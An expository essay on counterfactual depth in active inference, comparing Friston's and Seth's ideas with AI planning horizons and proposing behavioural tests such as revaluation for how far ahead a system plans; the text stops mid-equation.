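# Counterfactual depth: how far ahead a system must model the effects of its actions to have foresight

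## Where the idea comes from and what it says

Counterfactual depth is how far ahead a system models the consequences of its possible actions and takes them into account when choosing. We can measure it in steps, such as moves in a game, or in hours or years. The term comes from active inference, a theory of the brain that treats perception and action as parts of a single process of statistical inference. Karl Friston, a neuroscientist at University College London and the theory's main developer, set out the idea in *Am I Self-Conscious?* (2018), where he proposed that counterfactual depth separates creatures that plan from processes that only respond.

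Foresight is hard to judge from behaviour because two systems can do the same sensible thing for quite different reasons. Suppose two heating controllers both switch the boiler on at five in the morning, and both houses are warm by seven, when people get up. The first controller runs on a timer that an installer set years ago, so the foresight behind it was the installer's. The second has a model of how the house warms and cools. Each night it predicts what the temperature at seven would be if it started at four, at five, at six or not at all, and it picks the option with the best result. Only the second controller acts at five because of what would follow at seven. Friston's account tries to state exactly what the second controller has and the first lacks.

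### Surprise now and surprise later

Active inference starts from a world model, which its literature calls a generative model. This model assigns probabilities to the ways hidden causes in the surroundings produce what the system senses. A brain has no direct access to those causes, only to its own sensory signals. In *The Cybernetic Bayesian Brain*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth writes that when a brain's prediction doesn't match what it senses, it can revise the model until the prediction fits the input, or act on the world until the input fits the prediction.

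The theory measures such mismatches by "surprise", a technical quantity that has little to do with feeling surprised. It is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to an event. With natural logarithms, an event of probability one half scores about 0.7, and an event of probability one in a hundred scores about 4.6. Surprise depends on the creature. Whyte, Corcoran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Minimal Theory of Consciousness Implicit in Active Inference*, explain that an organism's model gives high probability to the observations that go with its usual, viable states. A mammal's model gives a high probability to a normal body temperature, so a dangerous chill is surprising in this sense even to an animal that knows why it is cold. Preferences are built into the model as expectations. An organism cannot compute its surprise exactly, so it approximates it with a quantity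 it can compute, variational free energy, which is never smaller than the surprise.

A reflex reduces free energy in the present by pushing a sensed value back when it drifts from its set point. Whyte and colleagues point out that planning is different because the observations that would follow an action have not arrived yet. The system has to treat them as random variables and average over what it might observe under each plan, meaning each sequence of future actions it is considering. The resulting score, called the expected free energy, depends on how far the plan's predicted outcomes are from the preferred ones and how ambiguous the observations would be. Whyte and colleagues treat the free energy that a reflex reduces as a special case of expected free energy, in which the observations have already arrived and no future action can change them.

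Minimising the two quantities can lead to different behaviour. Expected surprise is uncertainty. A system about to look at a fair coin faces an expected surprise of about 0.7 however the coin has landed, whereas one with good grounds for 99 to 1 odds on heads faces only about 0.06. A system that reduces expected surprise will therefore seek information. Friston's example is switching on the light in a dark room. A system that reduced only its present surprise might stay in the dark, where it can always predict blackness correctly. Critics of the theory call this the dark-room problem. The usual answer has been that organisms also have a standing expectation that they will not survive long by sitting in the dark. In *Active inference*, a later section of his essay, Seth prefers to say that organisms act to test their models as well as to confirm them. He adds that choosing a good test requires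 predictions about actions the organism has not taken and may never take. If he is right, curiosity requires some counterfactual modelling, just as prudence does.

### From the virus to the vegan

Friston starts with the question of what it takes for a thing to last. A drop of oil in water is still there to measure three minutes later, while a drop of ink has dispersed. Living things last in a more elaborate way than the oil, by returning again and again to a small set of the vast number of states they could occupy. A person, for example, gets up, brushes their teeth, drinks coffee and goes to work, and does much the same the next day. Mathematically, a system that keeps returning to the same states behaves as if it were minimising surprise, because its usual states are by definition the probable ones. The same equations can also describe the system as gathering evidence for a model of its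 world, and so as making inferences.

This proves rather a lot. It makes inference almost universal, and it takes in evolution, which Friston describes as nature testing phenotypes as hypotheses about what can survive in a given niche. If inference were enough for a mind, then natural selection would have one, and so would a virus. Friston thinks not, and he needs a line with the virus on one side and a vegan on the other. (Any person would have done as well as a vegan.)

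Friston argues that because an action's consequences come after it, a system that infers them must have a model that extends beyond the present, which he calls a model with temporal thickness. The model must also extend into the past, since it has to place the present somewhere within its span. Friston links this span to memory and to the human ability to relive the past and imagine the future.

Next he argues that a system with such a model would choose the action with the least expected surprise, because a system that chose actions which failed to minimise surprise would not go on existing. This *reductio* shows at most that systems which persist behave, on average, in ways that keep surprise low. It does not show that they have a model of the future, since the virus and the house with the timer persist without one. A reader could easily reverse the argument and infer such a model from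 the fact that a system does well, though Friston does not make this mistake, because he asks only about systems that already have a thick model.

A model of the future also branches. Friston pictures it as a decision tree, with the present at the root and possible distant outcomes as the leaves. With four possible actions at every step, there are 4 branches after one step, 1,024 after five and over a million after ten, even if each action has only one possible result. A creature can do only one thing at a time, so it has to select one course of action from all of these. Friston speaks of "counterfactual depth or richness" as if the two were the same, because looking further ahead brings more outcomes into view, but a system can have more depth and less breadth than another. A chess player who follows two promising lines for ten moves looks further ahead, but considers fewer options, than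 a player who checks all thirty legal moves and looks no further. An assessment of foresight should therefore not average depth and breadth.

The virus and the vegan differ in where selection takes place. Natural selection works among competing systems. Each variant of a virus has to actually replicate or fail, because the process can't try variants out beforehand. In a planner, selection takes place inside one system, which simulates several futures and acts on the one it expects to be least surprising, so it eliminates plans rather than organisms. In Friston's terms, evolution minimises surprise (it raises fitness) but not *expected* surprise, because it doesn't calculate the fitness to expect from the alternative courses it might take.

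Friston calls systems with thick models agents and proposes that they are also conscious. He describes consciousness as "nothing more than inference about *my* future". He thinks it is also self-consciousness, because the system models the results of its own actions. Losing consciousness, in sleep or coma, would mean that the model thins until only reflexes are left. Friston calls his answer polemical, and a later paper he co-wrote with Whyte and colleagues is more guarded. They tie conscious content to beliefs that can inform a choice between alternatives, and they remain agnostic about systems vastly different from humans and animals with similar brains.

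Friston also suggests an outward sign of thickness, the time a system takes to return to the same state. He has a latte in the park every morning and goes to midnight mass every Christmas, whereas a virus does not celebrate birthdays. This is a poor measure because a long rhythm can be built into a body, just as five o'clock was built into the timer. Periodical cicadas emerge every thirteen or seventeen years, but nobody thinks they plan that far ahead.

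The 2018 paper gives no number or minimum for counterfactual depth, and later papers use the term differently. In *Active Inference and Intentional Behaviour*, Friston, Salvatori and colleagues (2023) define it as "beliefs about the future sensory consequences of action pursuant to a policy" ("policy" is the field's word for a plan). In their view, a thermostat lacks such beliefs, but an insect might have them. The score they give for such behaviour considers only the next observation, so a single step of lookahead seems to be enough. *Conscious active inference I* (2025) instead attributes "temporal or counterfactual depth" to agents that consider an extended stretch of possible action rather than a single time step. The term therefore describes a yes-or-no property in the 2023 paper and something closer to an amount in the 2025 paper.

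### What "counterfactual" means here

In ordinary use, a counterfactual is something contrary to fact, as in "if she had caught the earlier train, she would have been on time." Friston says he uses the word in a narrower sense, for what has not *yet* happened. At midnight, all four of the heating controller's options (three start times and not starting at all) are counterfactual in his sense. By morning one of them has become fact, and only the other three are counterfactual in the ordinary sense. A program that goes back over a lost game and works out what a different move would have brought is reasoning about counterfactuals as most philosophers understand them, but it has no counterfactual depth in Friston's sense. It gains some only if it also looks ahead from the current position and chooses its move accordingly.

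Counterfactual depth can also be confused with counterfactual richness, which Seth (2014) introduced in *A predictive processing theory of sensorimotor contingencies* to explain why perceived objects seem real. A person looking at a tomato sees only the front of it, yet experiences a whole, solid, real object. Seth proposes that the brain's model includes predictions of how the view would change under many possible actions, such as leaning over or turning the tomato round, even if the person performs none of them. The richer this set of predictions, the more real the object seems. People with synaesthesia, who may see a colour whenever they read a certain letter, generally do not take the colour for a real thing in the world. Seth hypothesises that this is because their model of the colour includes few such predictions.

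A clear blue sky poses a problem for this theory. People can do little to change how it looks, apart from closing their eyes or turning away, so the model of it should be counterfactually poor, yet the sky does not seem unreal. Seth responded by distinguishing between feeling like an object and seeming real. The sky does not feel like an object, as the theory predicts. Unreality, he argued, comes instead from predictions that fail. An afterimage, for example, moves with the eyes, which nothing out in the world would do.

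Friston suspects that Seth uses "counterfactual" more broadly than he does, to include rival hypotheses about the present. That seems only partly right, since Seth's definition concerns actions the perceiver could take, whose effects would also lie in the future. The clearer difference is that richness depends on how many possible actions the model covers, while depth depends on how far ahead it predicts. A model can be rich even if every prediction reaches only half a second ahead. Neither idea originally came with a way to calculate it for a given system, and Otworowska, Kwisthout and van Rooij (2014), in *Counter-factual mathematics of counterfactual predictive models*, remark that Seth deliberately left the detailed mathematics aside.

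In *Perceptual presence*, a paper on counterfactual richness, the philosopher Wanja Wiese asked whether a counterfactual model has to concern the perceiver's own actions, or whether it might be just as relevant how a tomato would look if the wind blew or if it fell off the bush. Seth replied that such predictions are secondary, because the perceiver can only wait for the wind. Counterfactual depth also needs to be restricted to the system's own actions, and for a stronger reason, since a prediction about the wind becomes relevant to a choice only when the system compares what it could do about the wind.

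In *‘Seeing the Dark’*, Limanowski and Friston (2018) distinguish hierarchical depth from temporal thickness, two properties that the word "depth" tends to blur. Many models in this literature have hierarchical depth, meaning that they have several levels, with the higher ones tracking things that change slowly. This makes a model's picture of the world more stable, but a model could have many levels without ever comparing two actions. Temporal thickness concerns control, and is how far into the future a system can project its own course of action and the results.

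### The older idea of a planning horizon

Artificial intelligence had a plainer name for much of this before Friston's paper. Poole and Mackworth's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* lists the planning horizon among the dimensions along which designs for agents differ. The first edition, in its section *Planning Horizon* (2010), defines it as how far ahead the agent considers the consequences of its actions. Take away surprise and consciousness, and that is very nearly counterfactual depth. In the third edition, Poole and Mackworth (2023), in *Agent Design Space*, distinguish four cases:

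- A non-planning agent does not consider the future when it decides, or time does not come into its task.
- A finite-horizon planner looks ahead a fixed number of stages. A doctor who can run a test before treating a patient has two. An agent that looks only one step ahead is greedy, or myopic.
- An indefinite-horizon planner looks ahead a finite number of steps that nobody has fixed beforehand, as when a robot has to reach a certain room and does not know how many steps that will take.
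- An infinite-horizon planner plans on going on forever. The module that keeps a legged robot upright can never consider its job finished.

An infinite horizon means that a task has no end, but the model that does the task can still simulate only a short way ahead. A balancing module, for example, may run indefinitely while simulating only the next fraction of a second, over and over. The textbook also notes that parts of the same machine may have different horizons. In its example of a delivery robot, keeping stable has an infinite horizon, bringing someone a coffee has an indefinite one, and planning for a set number of hours has a finite one. Such a robot has at least three depths, so a single number can't describe it.

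Designers have a reason to keep horizons short, because every further step multiplies the branches to examine and so adds computing time. Poole and Mackworth remark that spending ten minutes working out what would have been best ten minutes ago is not much use. Their delivery robot cannot spend long computing the ideal way around a person in the corridor, and it may do better to act on a rough answer and recover afterwards.

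Poole and Mackworth write for people who build agents, and a builder knows an agent's horizon because they chose it. Someone studying a finished system or an animal has to infer the horizon from the outside. The textbook's example is a dog that turns round and runs when its owner calls, for a reward it will get on arrival. Poole and Mackworth say that a dog plausibly does not act for goals months away, while people work now for a holiday next year. That may well be right about dogs, but a dog that had simply learned to run at the sound of its name would turn round just as fast, so the response alone does not show whether the dog anticipates the reward.

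## Ruling out anticipation without choice

It makes sense to check that a system considers the effects of its own actions at all before asking how far ahead it looks. Many living things prepare for the future without considering what their actions will do. A horse starts growing its winter coat as the days shorten, but it does not compare winter with the coat to winter without it. Ivan Pavlov's research on digestion showed that the stomach and pancreas release enzymes before an animal eats. Physiologists call this kind of change in advance of a need allostasis, and distinguish it from homeostasis, in which the body corrects a disturbance that has already begun.

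*From allostatic agents to counterfactual cognisers* (Corcoran, Pezzulo and Hohwy, 2020) describes three imaginary creatures that help distinguish this sort of preparation from planning. The paper does not simulate them. All three resemble the gut bacterium *E. coli*, and each has a more elaborate world model than the one before it.

### Running and tumbling

The simplest creature is a single cell in water where food is unevenly spread. It can run, swimming straight ahead, or tumble, turning in a random direction before setting off again. Its model contains one fixed expectation, that food molecules will occupy the receptors on its surface. Empty receptors produce an error signal, which the creature compares with the previous one. It runs if the error has shrunk and tumbles if it has grown.

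This creature represents only whether its food supply is improving. It can't tell one nutrient from another, but this does no harm as long as they are all equally nourishing. The method requires few resources and usually leads the creature towards food. But the creature doesn't predict where a run will lead or what it might find after a tumble. It switches between these two actions by following a rule, not by choosing based on their consequences.

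If a little noise in the receptors briefly lowers the signal, the error grows and the creature tumbles out of a rich stream of food, because it has no record of earlier readings from which to tell that the dip is trivial. It can't find its way back either, because it keeps no map of where it has been. Real *E. coli* averages its readings over time and copes with noise much better. Corcoran and colleagues suspect that everything now alive may be more sophisticated than this sketch.

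### Preparing for the night

The next creature has a second level in its model and an internal clock with a cycle of about twenty-four hours. Suppose the water gets colder and thicker every night. The cold slows the creature's chemistry, and swimming through the thicker water takes more energy. At first the creature tumbles more often, as it would in a poor spot. Over time, its model comes to associate one phase of the clock with high energy use, whether the creature runs or tumbles. The creature can then do the chemical work that needs the most energy in the warm part of the day and only the essential reactions at night.

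This creature represents a daily cycle outside itself, even though it cannot sense light or temperature. It identifies this cycle by elimination. The effects of its own running and tumbling average out over twenty-four hours, so a pattern that repeats every day must have an outside cause. It has therefore learned to predict the part of its future that does not depend on its actions.

The prediction lets the creature wind down before the water has cooled, and it also keeps the creature from overreacting. On an unusually cold morning, the creature still becomes active at the usual hour and uses extra energy. But one cold morning is poor evidence about the mornings to come, and a creature that responded to every fluctuation would be back to tumbling at every dip in temperature.

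A change in the daily pattern itself does defeat it. Corcoran and colleagues give the example of moving from a European winter to an Australasian summer. The creature would keep preparing for the old nights until it had slowly re-estimated the cycle, much as a traveller's body stays on home time for a while after a long flight.

The clock creature has hierarchical depth, which Corcoran and colleagues call parametric depth, because a slow level of its model tracks the day while a fast level tracks the readings of the moment. It also has a long reach in time, since it prepares for conditions that are hours away. But its counterfactual depth is zero. At dusk it makes a single prediction, of cold, which leads it to wind down. It does not separately predict how the night would go if it wound down and how it would go if it stayed active.

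Limanowski and Friston draw the same line when they distinguish hierarchical depth from temporal thickness. They add that a model of several possible courses has to represent "fictive" time, which contains moments that will arrive only if the system acts in a certain way. The clock creature doesn't need to represent fictive time, because it models only the night, which will come whatever the creature does. Limanowski and Friston allow that slow levels may help a system look further ahead. Finding many levels in a system is therefore a reason to look for counterfactual depth, but it doesn't establish that the system has it.

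### Trying out actions in advance

The most elaborate creature can simulate what it would sense if it carried out a given plan in a given possible world. Corcoran and colleagues borrow the idea of possible worlds from the philosophers Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis, who used it to explain what makes a sentence such as "if I had tumbled, I would have starved" true. For the creature, a possible world is one setting of its model, such as "there is a lot of sunlight". Corcoran and colleagues give the example of a creature that can sense light and lives where the sun dries up patches of food. It simulates a tumble in a sunny world and in a dim one, judges which is more like its own world, and acts accordingly.

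Suppose that staying put gives the creature a 40 per cent chance of finding enough food in either world, while a tumble gives it a 60 per cent chance in the dim world and 20 per cent in the sunny one. If the creature gives the sunny world a probability of 0.2, a tumble has a 52 per cent chance of success, so it should tumble. If it gives the sunny world a probability of 0.7, a tumble has only a 32 per cent chance, so it should stay. At even odds, both options have a 40 per cent chance. But if the creature could first find out which world it was in, it could tumble in the dim one and stay in the sunny one, which would raise its chance to 50 per cent. It therefore has a reason to check the light. Corcoran and colleagues call this an epistemic action, meaning one that an agent takes for the information it brings. The clock creature has no use for such an action, because it has no pending decision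 that the information could change.

Simulation also lets a creature keep a second plan in case the first one fails. Such a creature copes better with sudden changes than the clock creature does. For example, a driver who notices oncoming traffic on the wrong side can remember that this country drives on the left and work out new actions at once, without weeks of gradual adjustment.

The simulating creature fails when its model leaves out a change. If the sun started to enrich the patches of food and the creature went on simulating dried-up ones, it would choose badly, and more simulation would not help. It can also fail when changes come too fast, because it may still be evaluating plans when it needs to act.

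In the example with the light, the simulating creature looks only one tumble ahead, while the clock creature prepares for a night that is hours away. The simulating creature still has the greater counterfactual depth, one step rather than zero, because only it compares possible actions. A long interval between an action and the event it prepares for is therefore not evidence of depth unless something also shows that the system compared actions.

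### Is the line the beginning of cognition?

Corcoran and colleagues place the beginning of cognition between the clock creature and the simulating creature. Active inference doesn't settle where cognition begins, since all three creatures keep their free energy low. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, whose work they build on, argued that cognition evolved to deal with variable surroundings and that it shades off gradually into simpler processes, which he calls proto-cognition. Corcoran and colleagues reply that this gradual picture may hide a real break between systems that track the world as it is and systems that can detach from it and consider how it might be.

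They do not exclude bacteria by definition. They would accept *E. coli* as a cognitive agent if experiments showed that it seeks out information to plan its next search for food, but not if simpler learning mechanisms could explain the behaviour. They also grant that simulation comes in degrees, and that some animals' versions may be much poorer than the human one.

The weak point in their argument is the claim of a break. They concede that sophisticated thought might emerge as allostatic systems grow more powerful and gain more levels, and that a sliding scale would then serve better than a dividing line. They don't prove that this can't happen. Even if one kind of system could develop into the other by small steps, a system that compares the outcomes of two actions would still differ from one that doesn't, but it would be unclear whether that difference should be the boundary of the mind.

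In *Is free-energy minimisation the mark of the cognitive?*, Kiverstein and Sims (2021) argue that Corcoran and colleagues require too much for cognition. They think an organism is cognitive if it regulates itself before a need arises and uses this to coordinate its behaviour with its surroundings. They object that Corcoran and colleagues' criterion would exclude organisms that can learn, remember and make decisions, and they describe several experiments on organisms without a nervous system.

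When an animal swallows *E. coli*, the bacterium first gets warmer and then runs short of oxygen. Tagkopoulos, Liu and Tavazoie (2008) warmed *E. coli* from 25 to 37 degrees and found that the bacteria cut back their oxygen-based respiration while oxygen was still plentiful. To test whether fixed chemistry was responsible, they then evolved bacteria in an artificial environment where warmth came before a *rise* in oxygen, and these bacteria stopped cutting back. Saigusa and colleagues (2008) exposed a slime mould to cool, dry air three times at hourly intervals. The mould slowed down each time, and again an hour later even though no dry air came.

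Kiverstein and Sims also cite work on purslane, a plant that does badly in shade. Novoplansky and colleagues (1990) put a plastic rim two centimetres high around purslane seedlings. Part of the rim was green, to imitate the light from a neighbouring plant, and the rest was grey, to imitate the shade of a lifeless object. The seedlings grew away from the green part, although the rim was so low that it affected their light only around sunrise and sunset.

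These results are good evidence that anticipation is widespread and doesn't require a brain, but they don't show that any of these organisms compares alternatives. A bacterium in which warmth triggers a cut in respiration would behave exactly as Tagkopoulos and colleagues observed, without predicting what would happen if it carried on as before. The change in the later experiment evolved, so, as with Friston's virus, selection took place among bacteria and not inside any one of them. The slime mould is a better case because it learned within its own lifetime. But it learned the timing of dry air that came regardless of what it did, so it belongs with the clock creature. The purslane is harder to place because the shade it will suffer depends on where it grows. Even so, a fixed tendency to grow away from light of that colour would produce the same result.

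Kiverstein and Sims also argue from a computer model of bacteria by Tschantz, Seth and Buckley (2020). The simulated bacteria that chose their actions by expected free energy learned the most useful models of their surroundings. This is a reason to think that comparing actions would be valuable to a bacterium, but it isn't evidence that real bacteria do it, because the programmers built the disputed ability into the simulated ones.

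Much of the disagreement is about what "minimising expected free energy" means. Corcoran and colleagues hold that a system can do this only if it has a model of what would follow from its actions. Kiverstein and Sims think that an organism can embody the necessary model in its chemistry and way of growing, so that it minimises expected free energy when its responses keep its future risks low. Both usages are coherent, but under the second a system qualifies by achieving a good result, whatever mechanism produced it, and someone judging foresight needs to know about the mechanism. Corcoran and colleagues warn that a system may behave as if it minimised free energy without calculating anything of the kind.

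The objection about learning and memory is stronger. Corcoran and colleagues' definition of cognition excludes some organisms that learn, so it differs greatly from how most psychologists use the word. They accept this consequence and do little to soften it. But this is an objection to their use of the word "cognition", and it doesn't show that the clock creature compares its options.

Gough (2023), in *Cognitive science meets the mark of the cognitive*, argues that both sides start in the wrong place. Neither side denies that the ability the other calls "cognition" exists. Biologists can study how allostasis and simulation each evolved, and calling one of them "cognition" explains nothing more about either. Gough also rejects the suggestion that a narrow definition underestimates bacteria, since a person can admire what bacteria do and still have reasons to call it something else.

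Gough argues more broadly that the concept of cognition serves to mark out what cognitive science studies, and that nobody should fix a science's subject in advance. Physicists once took their subject to be matter, understood as mechanisms that work by motion and contact, and physics matured partly by abandoning that view. Gough opposes even a provisional definition that researchers revise as they go, but this example seems to me a stronger argument against a permanent one.

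Gough is persuasive about the label "cognitive", though. Both sides can agree that the clock creature anticipates and that it doesn't simulate alternatives. A judgement about foresight depends on those facts, regardless of which creature counts as cognitive.

### Questions to put to an unknown system

Take again the two controllers that both switch the boiler on at five, a thermostat with a timer and a thermostat that simulates heating schedules. Suppose that the house is at 15 degrees overnight, the owner wants 19 degrees at seven, and the boiler warms the house by 2 degrees an hour. The simulating thermostat predicts that a start at four would reach 19 degrees by six and waste an hour of fuel, that a start at five would be just right, and that a start at six would get the house only to 17 degrees by seven. Four questions separate it from the timer:

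1. Does the system contain a prediction about anything later than the present? The timer holds a time and an instruction, but no prediction. The simulating thermostat predicts the temperature at seven.
2. Does the prediction change when the action changes? In the simulating thermostat it does, since each starting time gives a different temperature. A thermostat that received a weather forecast and always started early on cold nights would pass the first question and fail this one, because the forecast is the same whatever the boiler does. It would be the clock creature in a plastic case.
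3. Does the system compare the predictions for at least two actions, and does the comparison decide what it does? The simulating thermostat picks five o'clock because of how the three schedules came out. If it merely showed the results on a screen and started at five regardless, it would have no counterfactual depth.
4. When did the comparing happen, and where? For the timer, it happened years ago in the head of the installer, if it happened at all. For a bacterium's fixed response, natural selection did the work over many generations. A system that has learned from past results may rely on a cached value, a stored estimate of how good an action is, and compare no futures when it acts. The simulating thermostat does its comparing each night, before it starts the boiler.

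The simulating thermostat passes all four, so it has counterfactual depth, though only over a single night and for a single kind of action. This doesn't make it a cognitive agent even on Corcoran and colleagues' account, because they offer their criterion for living things.

When nobody can look inside the system, changing its circumstances can help show whether it simulates the effects of its actions. Suppose the owner installs a boiler that warms the house by 4 degrees an hour. The timer still starts at five, and the house is warm an hour too soon. The simulating thermostat starts at six on the first morning if it has the new heating rate. Without that rate, it also starts at five, but that mistake comes from missing information rather than a lack of foresight. The tester has to watch the first morning because a timer with a simple correction rule could eventually reach the same start time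 without simulating anything. If it started ten minutes later whenever the house had warmed up too early, it would start at six after six corrections.

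## Defining the quantity to be measured

The four questions about the thermostats show whether a system has counterfactual depth, but not how much. Active inference scores a plan by summing over future steps, so depth can be measured as the number of steps in that sum.

### Where the sum stops

The expected free energy of a plan π, scored over d future steps, is

$$G_d(\pi)=\sum_{k=1}^{d}\Big(\underbrace{D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[Q(o_k\mid\pi)\,\|\,P(o_k)\big]}_{\text{risk}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{Q(s_k\mid\pi)}\big[\mathrm{H}[P(o_k\mid s_k)]\big]}_{\text{ambiguity}}\Big)$$

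Here k counts steps from the present, o is what the system would observe at that step, and s is the state its surroundings would be in. Q gives the probabilities the system predicts under the plan, and P(o) gives the probabilities it would prefer. The risk term is zero when predictions and preferences match, and it grows as the plan makes unwelcome observations more likely. The ambiguity term, where H is entropy, measures how uncertain the observation would remain even if the system knew the true state. A plan that relies on a faulty thermometer has more ambiguity than one that relies on a good one. Priorelli and Stoianov, in *Deep Hybrid Models* (2025), use a sum of this kind to plan a simulated arm's movements.

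The depth is d, the last step in the sum, even if the earlier steps contribute nothing. *Sophisticated Inference* (Friston, Da Costa and colleagues, 2020) begins with a version that scores only the state at the end of a plan. The sum then has a single term, but a ten-step plan still has a depth of ten, because the system has to predict ten steps ahead to compute the score.

Counterfactual depth counts only the steps at which a system's alternative plans still lead to different outcomes, because an outcome that is the same under every plan doesn't affect the comparison between them. Suppose a robot will be in its charging dock at midnight whatever it does in the afternoon. Extending its predictions to midnight would make them reach hours further ahead without giving it any more foresight.

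### Two routes

Imagine a system at a junction. If it goes left, it receives a reward of 1 at once and nothing afterwards. If it goes right, it receives nothing for the first two steps and 3 on the third. In reinforcement learning, the usual score for a plan is the total reward over the steps considered:

$$V_d(\pi)=\sum_{k=1}^{d}\gamma^{\,k-1}\,r_k$$

In this formula, r is the reward at step k and γ is the discount factor, a number from 0 to 1 that shrinks a reward for each step of delay. For now, γ is 1, so delay does not reduce a reward.

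We can also express the example in terms of expected free energy by turning the rewards into preferences. Active inference treats a reward as the logarithm of a preferred probability, up to a constant. Friston and colleagues note that a difference of three units makes one outcome about twenty times as probable as another in the system's preferences. With three possible outcomes worth 0, 1 and 3, the preferred probabilities are about 0.04, 0.11 and 0.84. Nothing is uncertain or ambiguous here, so each step contributes only the surprise of its outcome, which is 3.17 for the outcome worth 0, 2.17 for the one worth 1 and 0.17 for the one worth 3.

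| Depth | Reward, Left | Reward, Right | Expected free energy, Left | Expected free energy, Right | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 2.17 | 3.17 | Left |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 5.34 | 6.34 | Left |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 8.51 | 6.51 | Right |

Higher is better for reward and lower is better for expected free energy, so the two scores agree at every depth. Planners of depth one and two go left, and a planner of depth three goes right, so we can't distinguish the first two by their choice at this junction.

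The scores can disagree when the system is uncertain, because plans that yield information also score better on expected free energy. Friston and colleagues simulated a rat with no preferred location in a maze of 64 squares, and it visited nearly every square in 64 moves because unexplored squares offered information. A system that had never been down the right-hand route might likewise take it to gain information, without predicting any prize. The two-route test therefore works only on a system that already knows what both routes contain.

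### Steps, decisions and seconds

The depth of three depends on how the designer divided up the route. Suppose each of the three steps takes ten seconds. With one-second steps, a planner would need a depth of thirty to reach the prize. If "follow the right-hand route to the end" were a single action, it would need a depth of one, though all three planners would be comparing the same futures.

Counting decisions avoids some of this arbitrariness. The right-hand route has three steps but only one decision, at the junction, because after that the system can only carry on. The number of decisions also better indicates how hard the planning is, since only a step with more than one option multiplies the futures to consider. Other agents' choices can also add branches. In *Theory of Mind Using Active Inference* (2025), the search alternates between one agent's actions and the other's, so a tree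 with six levels of action contains only three decisions by the planning agent.

Measuring depth in seconds makes it possible to compare systems with different step lengths and to tell whether a system anticipates effects a week away. But it is a poor measure of how difficult the planning is. A gardener who plants a bulb in October to have a flower in April looks six months ahead with one decision, while a chess player may consider a dozen decisions while looking less than a minute ahead.

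Describing the depth of a system with several levels takes more than one number. *Deep temporal models and active inference* (Friston, Rosch and colleagues, 2017) describes models in which each level runs through a whole sequence for every step of the level above. Suppose the top level looks three one-minute steps ahead and the bottom level looks ten steps of a tenth of a second. The system looks three minutes ahead, but only one second ahead in detail. A useful report of depth would therefore give, for each level that plans, the number of steps, how long each one lasts and how many of them involve a decision.

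### When impatience looks like shallowness

Now let the discount factor γ be less than 1. The reward on the left comes at the first step, so it keeps its full value of 1. The prize on the right comes two steps later, so its value is multiplied by γ twice. With γ at 0.9, the right-hand route is worth 0.9 × 0.9 × 3 = 2.43, and a planner of depth three still takes it. With γ at 0.5, it is worth 0.75, and the same planner goes left. The planner's choice changes when γ is about 0.58.

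The planner with γ at 0.5 behaves exactly like a planner of depth one, although its simulation reached the prize. Raising the prize can separate them. The first planner will go right for any prize above 4, while a planner of depth one or two will go left even if the prize is a million, because its sum stops before the prize. But a very impatient planner may need a very large prize, such as more than 100 when γ is 0.1. If a system goes right for a bigger prize, the tester can rule out a sum that stops short of the prize, but if the system keeps going left, it may be either shallow or extremely impatient.

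People sometimes call 1/(1 − γ) the effective horizon, where γ is the discount factor. It is ten steps when γ is 0.9 and two when γ is 0.5, and it equals the total weight given to an endless stream of equal rewards. It summarises how much weight a system gives to future rewards, but a system can give distant rewards nearly full weight without simulating any future steps.

### When habit looks like depth

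A system with cached values is the usual example. Suppose it stores a number for each action in each place, starting at zero. After every action, it replaces the stored number with the reward it just received plus the highest number stored for the next place. The right-hand route leads from the junction through two rooms to a third, which contains the prize. On the system's first walk along this route, only the step from the second room into the third gains a value of 3. On the second walk, the step from the first room into the second gains the same value, and on the third walk, so does the choice of "right" at the junction. The system has to take these walks by chance or to explore. After them, it compares a stored 3 with a stored 1 and goes right every time, with no model of where either route leads.

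The learner now behaves just like the planner of depth three. A revaluation test can distinguish them. The tester removes the prize while neither system is watching, then tells both that it is gone. If a system doesn't understand language, the tester can instead carry it to the second room and let it walk into the empty third. Then the tester puts each system back at the junction and watches which way it goes first.

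The planner changes the reward for the third room in its world model, adds up 0, 0 and 0 for the right-hand route, and goes left. The learner has updated its value for the last step to 0, but its stored value for "right" at the junction is still 3, so it goes right. On that walk the lower value passes back to the step out of the first room, and on the next walk it reaches the junction, so the learner wastes two walks before it switches. As with the new boiler, only the first choice after the change counts. The learner's past results at the junction all favour going right, so it can change its first choice only if something in it connects that choice with the room that has changed.

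A one-step search with a good learned estimate of later value falls in between. It simulates going right, predicts that this leads to the first room, and looks up a stored value of 3 for that room. It then compares 0 + 3 with 1 and goes right. Many game-playing programs work like this with deeper searches. *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for rho-POMDPs* (2026) describes a version for active inference that extends planning beyond what an exact search can cover by using expected free energy as the estimate at the ends of the search. At the junction, the system's simulated depth is one. Its estimate contains information from further along the route, but only as a record of past results. If the prize disappears and the tester says so, the system will still go right, because its simulation stops at the first room and its estimate for that room is out of date.

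This suggests that revaluation can measure depth as well as detect it. The tester changes an outcome one step away, then two steps away, and so on, and finds the most distant change that immediately alters the system's first choice. A change in the third room should affect a three-step search but not a one-step search.

A system with foresight can still fail the test because it didn't understand or believe the news. A system can also pass without simulating anything at the junction. A learner that replays its old walks from memory between the news and the test could make the two corrections beforehand and go left on its first try. Whether that counts as planning in advance or quick learning is partly a matter of definition, but the tester can reduce the problem by leaving no time between the news and the choice.

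Another system might store where each first action usually leads, along with a separate list of what each place is worth. When told that the third room is empty, it multiplies the two and goes left. It deserves some credit for depth because it compares predicted consequences, but it can't work out new ones. If the prize stays where it is and the tester announces that a wall now blocks the way out of the first room, this system will still go right, because its record of where "right" leads hasn't changed, while a planner that simulates each step will go left. Testers should therefore change both what an outcome is worth and how to reach it.

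### Predicting one's own choices

A planner with a depth of one needs to predict only what its next action will do. From the second step on, the outcome also depends on what the planner will choose next, and that choice will depend on what it has learned by then. So a deeper planner needs a model of its own future beliefs and decisions.

The simplest planners avoid this by fixing the whole sequence of actions in advance. Friston and colleagues, in *Sophisticated Inference*, call them unsophisticated, borrowing a term from economics for how far an agent has beliefs about beliefs. An unsophisticated agent asks what would happen if it took an action, while a sophisticated one asks what it would then *believe* about what would happen. The score for an action becomes

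$$G(o_k,a_k)=\text{risk}_{k+1}+\text{ambiguity}_{k+1}+\mathbb{E}\big[G(o_{k+1},a_{k+1})\big]$$

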